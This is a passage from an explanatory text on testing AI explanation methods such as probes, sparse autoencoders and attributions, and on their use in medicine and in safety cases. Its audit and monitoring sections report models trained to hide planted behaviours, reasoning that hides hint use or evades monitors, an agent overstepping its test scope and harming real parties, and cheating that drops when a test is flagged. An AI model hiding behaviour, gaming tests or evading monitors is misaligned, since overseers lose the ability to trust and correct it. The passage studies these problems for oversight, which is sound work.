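The tester collects texts with and without the property, records the activations, often at the last token, and fits the probe's weights w and constant b. The probe can learn a shortcut of its own. Suppose a language model reads referral letters, L measures the findings a letter describes, and T is 1 if the letter has a certain hospital's letterhead. A probe for disease trained on 49 letters from sick patients with L = T = 1 and 49 from healthy patients with L = T = 0 would normally give L and T equal weight. For a healthy patient whose letter has the letterhead (L = 0, T = 1), it would then give a 0.5 probability of disease.

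A probe needs a named property, but the sparse autoencoders described earlier do not. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) states the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average over many activation lists x of

‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ Σⱼ |E(x)ⱼ|

The encoder E turns x into a much longer list of unit values, and the decoder D rebuilds x from them. The second term is a penalty that keeps most units at zero, but it also shrinks the others. For example, if a unit with a decoder direction of length 1 should have the value 1.41 and λ is 0.2, the total is lowest when the unit's value is 1.31. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

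These dictionaries typically have 16,384 to 262,144 units, according to *DECODE* (2026), so people can't inspect them all. Instead, another language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a label for it. The labels can be wrong, and some units may have no sensible label. For example, *DECODE* describes two units that respond to different sets of mathematical terms, with no discernible distinction between the sets.

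### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows how active units contributed to one answer. To build it, a program replaces parts of the model with sparse units that approximate the same calculation, then runs the modified model on a single prompt. It multiplies each active unit's value by its effect on each later unit, holding fixed which tokens the model draws information from. It then removes weak links and draws the rest as a graph. Whatever the sparse units fail to reproduce should appear as a separate error term.

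Suppose the letter-reading model computes z = L + 3T − 2, and the letterhead acts through an intermediate unit labelled "specialist clinic". For a letter with L = 1 and the letterhead, the graph has two paths to the answer. The path from the letterhead through "specialist clinic" contributes 3, and the path from the findings contributes 1. If the graph is right, switching off the "specialist clinic" unit will lower z from 2 to −1. The tester can check this by switching the unit off in the original model.

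When a letter has no letterhead, that unit is inactive and the graph leaves it out. The graph therefore misses the effect of the missing letterhead, as attributions with a zero baseline do. Like any local explanation, the graph also describes only one input.

### Readable units in random networks

A sensible label doesn't show that training taught the model the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null-model test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 units from each autoencoder, and scored each label by how well it predicted where the unit was active.

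The trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, particularly with the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token new random input values every time it appeared. The labels for the random networks may well be accurate, since information about the words survives random weights and a unit that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to label.

To detect such units, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens:

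H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on token t. A unit active on one token has an H of 0, and a unit equally active on eight tokens has an H of 3. H rose from layer to layer in the trained models but generally stayed low in the random ones. A high H alone isn't enough, because the control also had high values.

Testers can also retrain the autoencoder from another random start and see which units reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the units that reappeared were easier to label. The share whose labels perfectly predicted their activity on new text was about 4.5 times as large as among the units that didn't reappear. Those other units were more likely to respond to spelling, capitals or punctuation. Some of them still helped rebuild the activations, so a unit that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily meaningless.

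### Simple probes on shifted text

If sparse units correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier built on them might work better when the text changes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They built one set of classifiers directly on the model's activations and another on the sparse units whose average values differed most between the two classes.

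A simulated user chose the best method for each task using validation data, with and without sparse-unit probes among the options. When data was ample and balanced, the user chose a sparse-unit probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average test performance. Sparse units also had no average advantage when data was scarce or unbalanced.

Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test texts for eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. An ordinary logistic regression probe generally did better than one built on sparse units. In the task of recognising the phrase "living room", one of the eight chosen units responded, according to its label, to scientific equipment. Keeping only the unit for living rooms raised the AUC on the translated texts by 0.024. The labels therefore helped find irrelevant units,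 although simpler methods could provide similar insights.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that ordinary probes struggle with long texts and conversations of many turns, so a probe that works on single questions needs new tests before anyone relies on it to monitor an agent.

### Audits of planted behaviour

In an auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and three of the teams found the objective. Four teams are too small a sample to compare the tools they used.

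In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained half the versions on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations showing it. They then trained every version not to disclose its behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method.

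The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the answer's opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
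| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most with models trained on documents and with the milder method against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations with the milder method, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. After the stricter training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

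Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case, where a model had learned to argue against AI regulation. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the active units. With each of two prompting tools, it noticed in 15 of 16. This model was among the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

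The agent often had the evidence but didn't use it. In one model that wrote fake solutions to programming tests, units for test formats were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might learn more from the same units. The exercise may also be too easy, because narrow retraining leaves traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that developed gradually.

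### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at unexpected behaviour in ordinary models. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 answers to each prompt, and an AI investigator picks out an odd behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that computes

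floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is at least 0 and below 1. With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names must have caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and natural-language autoencoders (which describe activations in words). Another AI model saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most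 15.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and predictors from three companies, and an overnight automated search for better settings didn't change it. Karvonen had also led the work on activation oracles, which makes the negative result more credible. The tools usually showed both the suspected cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. For edits that had an effect, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

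The predictor could read the activations but not change them, so the experiment isn't evidence against switching units off to test their effect. It does suggest that a list of active units is better for finding hypotheses than for choosing between them. Editing the prompt can test competing hypotheses directly, and a full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

### Expected variation in text

For text, the output-response rules have to cover meaning. For example, the answer to "A child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kg. What is the dose?" is 300 mg.

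| Change | Example | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What dose does a 20 kg child need at 15 mg per kg?" | 300 mg |
| Order | The dose per kg comes before the weight | 300 mg |
| Language | The same question in French | 300 mg |
| Irrelevant addition | "Her brother weighs 30 kg." | 300 mg |
| Changed number | The child weighs 24 kg | 360 mg |

A model that had memorised "300 mg" would pass the first four tests and fail only the last. Someone also has to check that each edit has the intended effect, because reordering instructions can change their meaning and a translation can introduce an error.

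Because answers vary, the tester should sample each version several times. A change from 26 errors in 30 answers to 1 in 30 is clear, but a change from 15 to 20 could easily be chance. Repeated samples only measure how much the model's answers to one question vary, so the tester still needs to try many different questions.

Rewriting a text can also change much more than the intended feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared switching off a unit with having a language model remove the unit's feature from the text. For a unit that responded to punctuation, switching it off raised the detector's score by 0.374 on average, but rewriting lowered the score by 0.122. The rewriting changed the target unit by only 0.01, on a scale where 1 means complete removal, but changed the other active units by an average of 0.22. The fall in score is therefore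 almost no evidence of how punctuation affects the detector. Testers should measure the target unit before and after each edit, and discard edits that leave it almost unchanged.

### Comparing internal features across versions

Two versions of a sentence may have different numbers of tokens, so the tester can't compare activations token by token. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, added the same short phrase to the end of each text and compared the units active at the last token. Their measure is

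overlap = (units in both top-k lists) / k

If each list has ten units and seven are in both, the overlap is 0.7. The earlier measure, which divides by the number of distinct units across both lists, gives 7/13, or about 0.54, so a report should state which measure it uses.

When one word was replaced with a synonym, the sets of active units before and after overlapped by only 66% to 73% on average across five combinations of language model and autoencoder. The replacement never switched any of the five individually selected units on or off, but Li and colleagues had chosen units with especially high or low activations, so most of the turnover was probably among units with moderate activations. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives an example in which rewording a sentence moved one unit from 128th place to 205th, so an autoencoder that keeps only the top 150 would drop it.

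When Li and colleagues searched for harmful one-token edits, the overlap fell to about 20% to 30%. Linear probes on the model's activations could still be used to identify the general subject or tone, and their error rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The instability therefore seems to come largely from the autoencoder, so a change in units after a small edit doesn't by itself show that the model processes the text differently.

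It helps to measure the overlap for unrelated texts, to see how low it can go, and for harmless rewordings, to see how much it varies when the meaning stays the same. The tester should then measure it for an edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "a shadow on the lung" with "no shadow on the lung". If the overlap falls no further than it does for a synonym, it isn't a useful measure of that difference, and comparing one strong, relevant unit or a probe for the finding would be better.

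### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like an explanation, but it is also output, and it may leave out what determined the answer. The usual test plants a hint in the prompt, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness = (answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it) / (answers changed by the hint)

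If a hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 10 of them, the score is 25%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found scores as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

Newer models can acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but omit it from the answer that users see. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A tester who can read only the answers would miss nearly all of these acknowledgments.

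The scores also depend on the scoring method. In the same study, one AI judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while a combination of keyword search and another model put it at 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little when the models were scored by different methods.

Probes of a model's activations can sometimes reveal whether it uses a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied before a model had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints just as well as an AI monitor did after reading the full reasoning. Probes applied afterwards did better than the monitor. But those probes were trained to detect a known kind of hint, and a tester facing an unknown shortcut has no examples to train one on.

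Results from planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved models' explanations by 35 percentage points in the hint setting but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. They trained models on the results of CHIVE's edits, which improved the models' predictions of their own behaviour on new kinds of prompt, including prompts with hints. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

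Written reasoning has also become a less reliable check on one of the newest models. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told about a monitor. Forkast reports that by September, a score for this ability had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning. Gizmodo reports that in one test, just mentioning a monitor could shorten the reasoning disproportionately.

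OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a monitor that worked on the older model needs to be tested again on Astra.

### Long sessions and signs of a test

An agent's session can run for hours, and each action changes what the model reads next, so nobody can list the inputs in advance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The true rate under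 those conditions could plausibly be between 10% and 36%, so a single run would probably have shown nothing wrong.

Companies now use internal features to search such sessions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its units had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", and gradients helped identify which units affected the output. Another summary, *Section 4b*, says an automated system used units for deception, reward hacking and awareness of tests to screen samples from training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported internal signs that the model recognised some reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Such searches can miss a problem that has no label.

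A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The design is the same as adding a tag to an X-ray. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and the line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. But if the effect is general, the model's good results in obvious tests would overstate how well it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

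Models do not always mention that they have detected a test, so Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness in their activations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure shows neither how much the behaviour changed nor in which direction.

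Changing a language model's activations can help measure how much its behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. As with image networks, such an experiment needs random directions as a control. If cheating rises when researchers suppress the test-related direction but not when they suppress random ones, they have much better evidence that the model was behaving well because it recognised the test.

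## What explanations cannot prove about behaviour

An explainer can pass every check described so far without showing how a model will behave. Two models can have identical attributions but respond to the same change in opposite ways. A supplier can build a model whose explanations look harmless even if its behaviour is not. Doctors can follow a model's wrong diagnosis even when it comes with an explanation.

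### Opposite behaviour behind the same attribution

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, but very different models can agree on those two scores. Suppose two models each have one input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 6 · max(0, x − 2/3)

Models A and B both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x gets an attribution of 1 in both. But B's score peaks at 2 before x reaches 1 and is falling at that point. Raising x to 1.1 raises A's score to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.7. If x measures signs of disease, B gives a slightly sicker patient a lower score, and the attribution does not show this.

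*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, generalises this to explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up as above. It is linear if, whenever one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, the attributions for the first model are the sums of the attributions for the other two. The result also requires a class of models rich enough to include some that behave one way near an input and quite differently elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

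A tester then asks a yes/no question about behaviour near the input, such as whether the score rises when a feature rises slightly, and answers it from the attributions alone. Whatever rule the tester uses,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence. Each is taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Guessing by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher total.

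Without changing a model near the input, we can alter it elsewhere until its attribution reaches a chosen value. We can do this both to a model that shows the behaviour and to one that lacks it, and each will still behave as before near the input. The two models then have the same attribution, so any rule that judges the behaviour from the attribution alone will be wrong about one of them.

The result covers two common uses of attributions, finding spurious features and advising people what to change to get a different decision. It applies even when the attribution is zero. For example, if a score rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, x gets an attribution of zero, although the score is changing at x = 1.

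The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that attributions for ordinary trained networks are usually misleading. If the tester knows that a model is linear, as the invented classifier is, the attributions reveal its weights. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. At x = 1 the gradient is 1 for A and −3 for B, so it distinguishes them, though it has the other weaknesses described earlier.

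Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. For A and B, two runs are enough, one at x = 1 and one at x = 1.1. With many features, the tester can run the model on random changes within a stated range and bound the failure rate as in any other test. The bound holds only for one image and one kind of change.

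Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on models that bend many times. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The product f = abc illustrates the problem. When all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero, each input has a Shapley value of ⅓. Subtracting c's share suggests that setting c to 0 would lower the output to ⅔, but the output actually falls to 0. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. In the example above, a single attribution of 1 to the group {a, b, c} would be accurate.

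*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. Suppose features *a* and *b* are always equal in the data, and one training run produces the model 3*a* while another produces 3*b*. The two models give every patient the same score, but a faithful ranking puts *a* first for one and *b* first for the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one model or leave the features tied.

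### When a complete explanation is too long to read

All these results concern attributions. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on explanations of any kind. They show that four conditions can't all hold together:

| Condition | How Suzuki and Wang measure it |
|---|---|
| Complex environment | C(y \| x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from the input x |
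| Good performance | A low value of −log Q(y \| x), where Q is the probability the model gives to the right output |
| Interpretable explanation | A short length ℓ, which is necessary but not sufficient |
| Complete faithfulness | A fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation, to any precision |

With lengths in bits and averages taken over all cases, the limit is

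average of [−log₂ Q(y | x)] + average of [ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ average of C(y | x) + constant

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that produces the output y. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities, and then needs only about −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits to identify y. The explanation and these bits together can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces y.

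The inequality sets a lower limit on the length of an explanation, but that limit is often small. Suppose C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the input, is 1,000 bits, and specifying the answer still takes 200 bits given the model's probabilities. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs at least 781 bits, or about 110 characters of plain text. A program can always just print the answer, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the answer itself. For a yes/no diagnosis it is tiny, however complicated the X-ray, so the inequality puts no useful limit on the explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the difficulty of explaining real image classifiers.

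A simple calculation gives a stronger argument about large models. Their weights and code are already a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with seven billion 8-bit weights takes up 56 billion bits, and that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years. Whether a much shorter faithful description exists is unknown. C(y | x) can't be computed in general, and Suzuki and Wang only hypothesise that language is complex enough for their limit to matter.

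They conclude that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible, but the theorem covers only complete faithfulness and doesn't establish how good a partial explanation can be. A tester who wants to know whether a tag changes the diagnosis doesn't need a complete explanation.

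### Models built to look harmless

A model can also be built to mislead the tester. LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on altered copies of an input, which often look unusual. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by adding a detector that distinguished real inputs from altered ones. The model then applied a discriminatory rule to the real inputs and a harmless rule to the altered ones.

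The invented classifier could do the same by computing z = L + 3T − 2 for an untouched image and z = 2L − 1 for an image with greyed-out parts. Nearly all of LIME's copies have greyed-out parts, so LIME would give the disease a weight of about 2 and the tag a weight of about 0.

Shapley values are harder to fool because they must add up to the real score. For the tagged image with L = 1, the score is −1 with both features greyed out, 1 with only the disease visible, −1 with only the tag visible and 2 when the image is untouched. This gives the tag a Shapley value of 0.5 and the disease 2.5. Without the trick, the tag's value would be 3 and the disease's would be 1. Slack and colleagues also found SHAP harder to fool than LIME.

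A deletion test that uses grey patches fails in the same way. Covering the tag lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the answer is still "diseased". A real photograph of the same patient without the tag scores −1, which changes the answer.

A supplier can also mislead an auditor without changing the model, by picking reference data that makes a sensitive feature look unimportant. Laberge and colleagues showed how in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. In the invented example, if every reference image has a tag, the tag's interventional Shapley value for a tagged patient falls from 1.5 to 0. Auditors should therefore draw the reference data themselves.

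Dombrowski and colleagues altered the input instead, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, from 2019. They added changes to photographs that people could hardly see. The network's output stayed almost the same, but the heatmap took on a pattern of the researchers' choosing. This is possible because a function can be almost flat in value and still have steep ripples. For example, in

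f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.001, but the gradient swings between −4 and 6. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed smoothing the network's function before computing the explanation, which in this example brings the gradient back to about 1.

Members of the same group later altered the network so that it gave the same answers but produced misleading heatmaps. They defended against this by keeping only the part of an explanation that corresponds to changes found in real data. This can also remove useful information. L equals T in 98 of the 100 invented images, so among those 98 the two values only change together. Projecting onto that direction changes the original classifier's gradient from (1, 3) to (2, 2). It also changes the gradient of a sound classifier, z = 4L − 2, from (4, 0) to (2, 2), so the tester can no longer tell which classifier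 uses the tag.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that pictures of what a unit responds to can also be manipulated. Activation maximisation produces images that look unlike photographs, so a network can process them along a separate path. A unit that responds to hospital tags in X-rays could then appear to respond to lungs. The researchers also proved that such pictures are reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. Looking at real images that activate the unit is a partial defence.

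These attacks are useful to the person who built the model only if it behaves badly on real inputs. Testing matched real images with and without the suspected feature therefore exposes the behaviour, whatever the explainer shows. This works only if the tester suspects the right feature and the supplier cannot tell test images from ordinary ones.

### What people do with explanations

A faithful explanation can still fail to help the person who reads it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study that the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. Each then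 saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one, and about half of the participants also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations made no statistically significant difference when the model was biased. The 95% interval for their effect was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

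Other tests of visual explanations also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, but that further rise wasn't significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes found the AI and its explanations useful, but their diagnoses hardly improved, so asking doctors whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

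Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If these effects were the same for any AI, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 52% of the time. For the invented classifier, which is right on 98% of the test images, the average gain would be 4.1 points. But for patients in the two groups that break the pattern, explanations would only lower accuracy.

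In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Experience seems to give people some protection against wrong AI advice. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that AI generally improved both groups' diagnoses of skin disease. However, the lay people tended to accept wrong advice, while the clinicians were more likely to notice it. According to DHInsights, explanations often raised participants' confidence whether or not the AI was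 right, and some lay people found even deliberately poor explanations convincing.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

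Part of that gain may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave the standard output. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

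Step-by-step reasoning also didn't clearly help radiologists catch mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. When shown a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. The format of an explanation can evidently matter a great deal, and more detail doesn't always make people more critical.

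### The right features, used wrongly

A faithful explanation doesn't prove that a model is correct. With a baseline of zero, the repaired classifier, z = 2L − 1, and a faulty version, z = 2L − 5, receive the same attributions for every image, 2L for the disease and zero for the tag. The faulty version uses the right feature, but its threshold is so high that it classifies all 100 test images as healthy, including those of every diseased patient. Attributions leave out the constant, so they can't reveal this error, but an ordinary accuracy test would.

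A different fault can pass the accuracy test as well:

z = 2L − 1 − 10 · max(0, L − 2)

The test set contains only images with L = 0 or L = 1. For these, the classifier has the same scores, gradients and attributions as the repaired one, and classifies all 100 correctly. But at L = 3 the score is −5, so it sends the sickest patients home. No explanation of the test images, however faithful, could have revealed this error, because the last term is zero for all of them and for all inputs near them.

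More explanations of similar images wouldn't help. The tester needs images of severe disease or a proof that covers the whole range of L from 0 to 3. For a real network, such a proof is subject to the size limits described earlier.

### Why partial explanations are still useful

Defenders of explainers can accept these limits and still argue that testers rarely need proof of correctness. No number of successful tests can prove a claim about every image, such as "adding a tag never changes the diagnosis", but one confirmed failure refutes it. Even an incomplete explanation can lead the tester to such a failure.

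*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) shows how an experiment can test an explanation. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, was classifying skin lesions. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved its predictions for patients with darker skin but made them worse for patients with lighter skin. The paper's explainer ranked visual concepts by importance and pointed to blue and purple markings on the skin. The researchers then drew such markings on artificial images of plain skin. Consistent with the explainer's results, when the prompt included worked examples, the markings still mattered on darker skin but no longer did on lighter skin. Because the images were artificial, the size of the effect may differ for real patients. The evidence for the shortcut still comes from the experiment, so it would hold even if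 the explainer were unreliable in other cases.

Explainers can also save a lot of work. Suppose a tester has 50 candidate shortcuts, only one of them real, and needs 300 images to test each. Testing them in random order would take about 25 tests on average to find the real one. An explainer that ranked it in the top five would cut this to at most five tests, even if the other four were false alarms.

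An explanation that shows nothing wrong gives some reassurance but is far from proof that a model is sound. Suppose that 30% of models of some type rely on a shortcut, and that a tester using an explainer raises an alarm for 60% of those models and 20% of the sound ones. An alarm raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 56%, which is enough to justify an experiment but not to conclude that the model relies on a shortcut. If the tester raises no alarm, the probability falls to 18%. If a supplier has hidden the shortcut so well that alarms are no more common for defective models than for sound ones, the probability stays at 30%.

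## Placing explanations in a safety argument

An explanation that shows nothing wrong makes it somewhat less likely that the model relies on a shortcut, but developers need other evidence before they can call the model safe. Engineers collect such evidence in a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use.

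### How a safety case works

A safety case divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Each claim comes with its assumptions, such as which patients it covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence from the argument that links it to the claim. Suppose adding or removing a tag changes none of a classifier's answers on 300 images, and the developers claim that tags change at most 1% of answers. Their argument is that the images came from 300 different patients, chosen in the same way as the patients the hospital will see. A reviewer can accept the test result and still reject this argument, for example because the images came from only 30 patients.

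For a chest X-ray classifier, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to help radiologists at hospitals A, B and C diagnose the disease in adults. The smaller claims could be:

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What explanations add |
|---|---|---|
| The training data represent these patients | Records of how staff collected and labelled the images | Influence functions can point to mislabelled or untypical images |
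| The classifier uses the visible signs of disease | Tests that add or remove one feature | Global explanations suggest which features to test |
| It gets at most 5% of images wrong in each group | Labelled images from each group | Local explanations of the errors suggest causes |
| It withstands the expected variation | Graded and pairwise tests, data from other hospitals | A changed explanation can reveal a switch to another feature |
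| It passes unfamiliar images to a person | Tests with held-out kinds of image | Little, unless the detector itself uses explanations |
| Radiologists notice its mistakes | A trial with radiologists | The trial has to include any explanations they will see |

The main claim is true only if all six are true. If each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%.

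### A network that advises when to stop ventilation

Jia and colleagues built part of a safety case for a real medical task. Patients who can't breathe unaided may need a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The researchers trained a convolutional network to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour. The training data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

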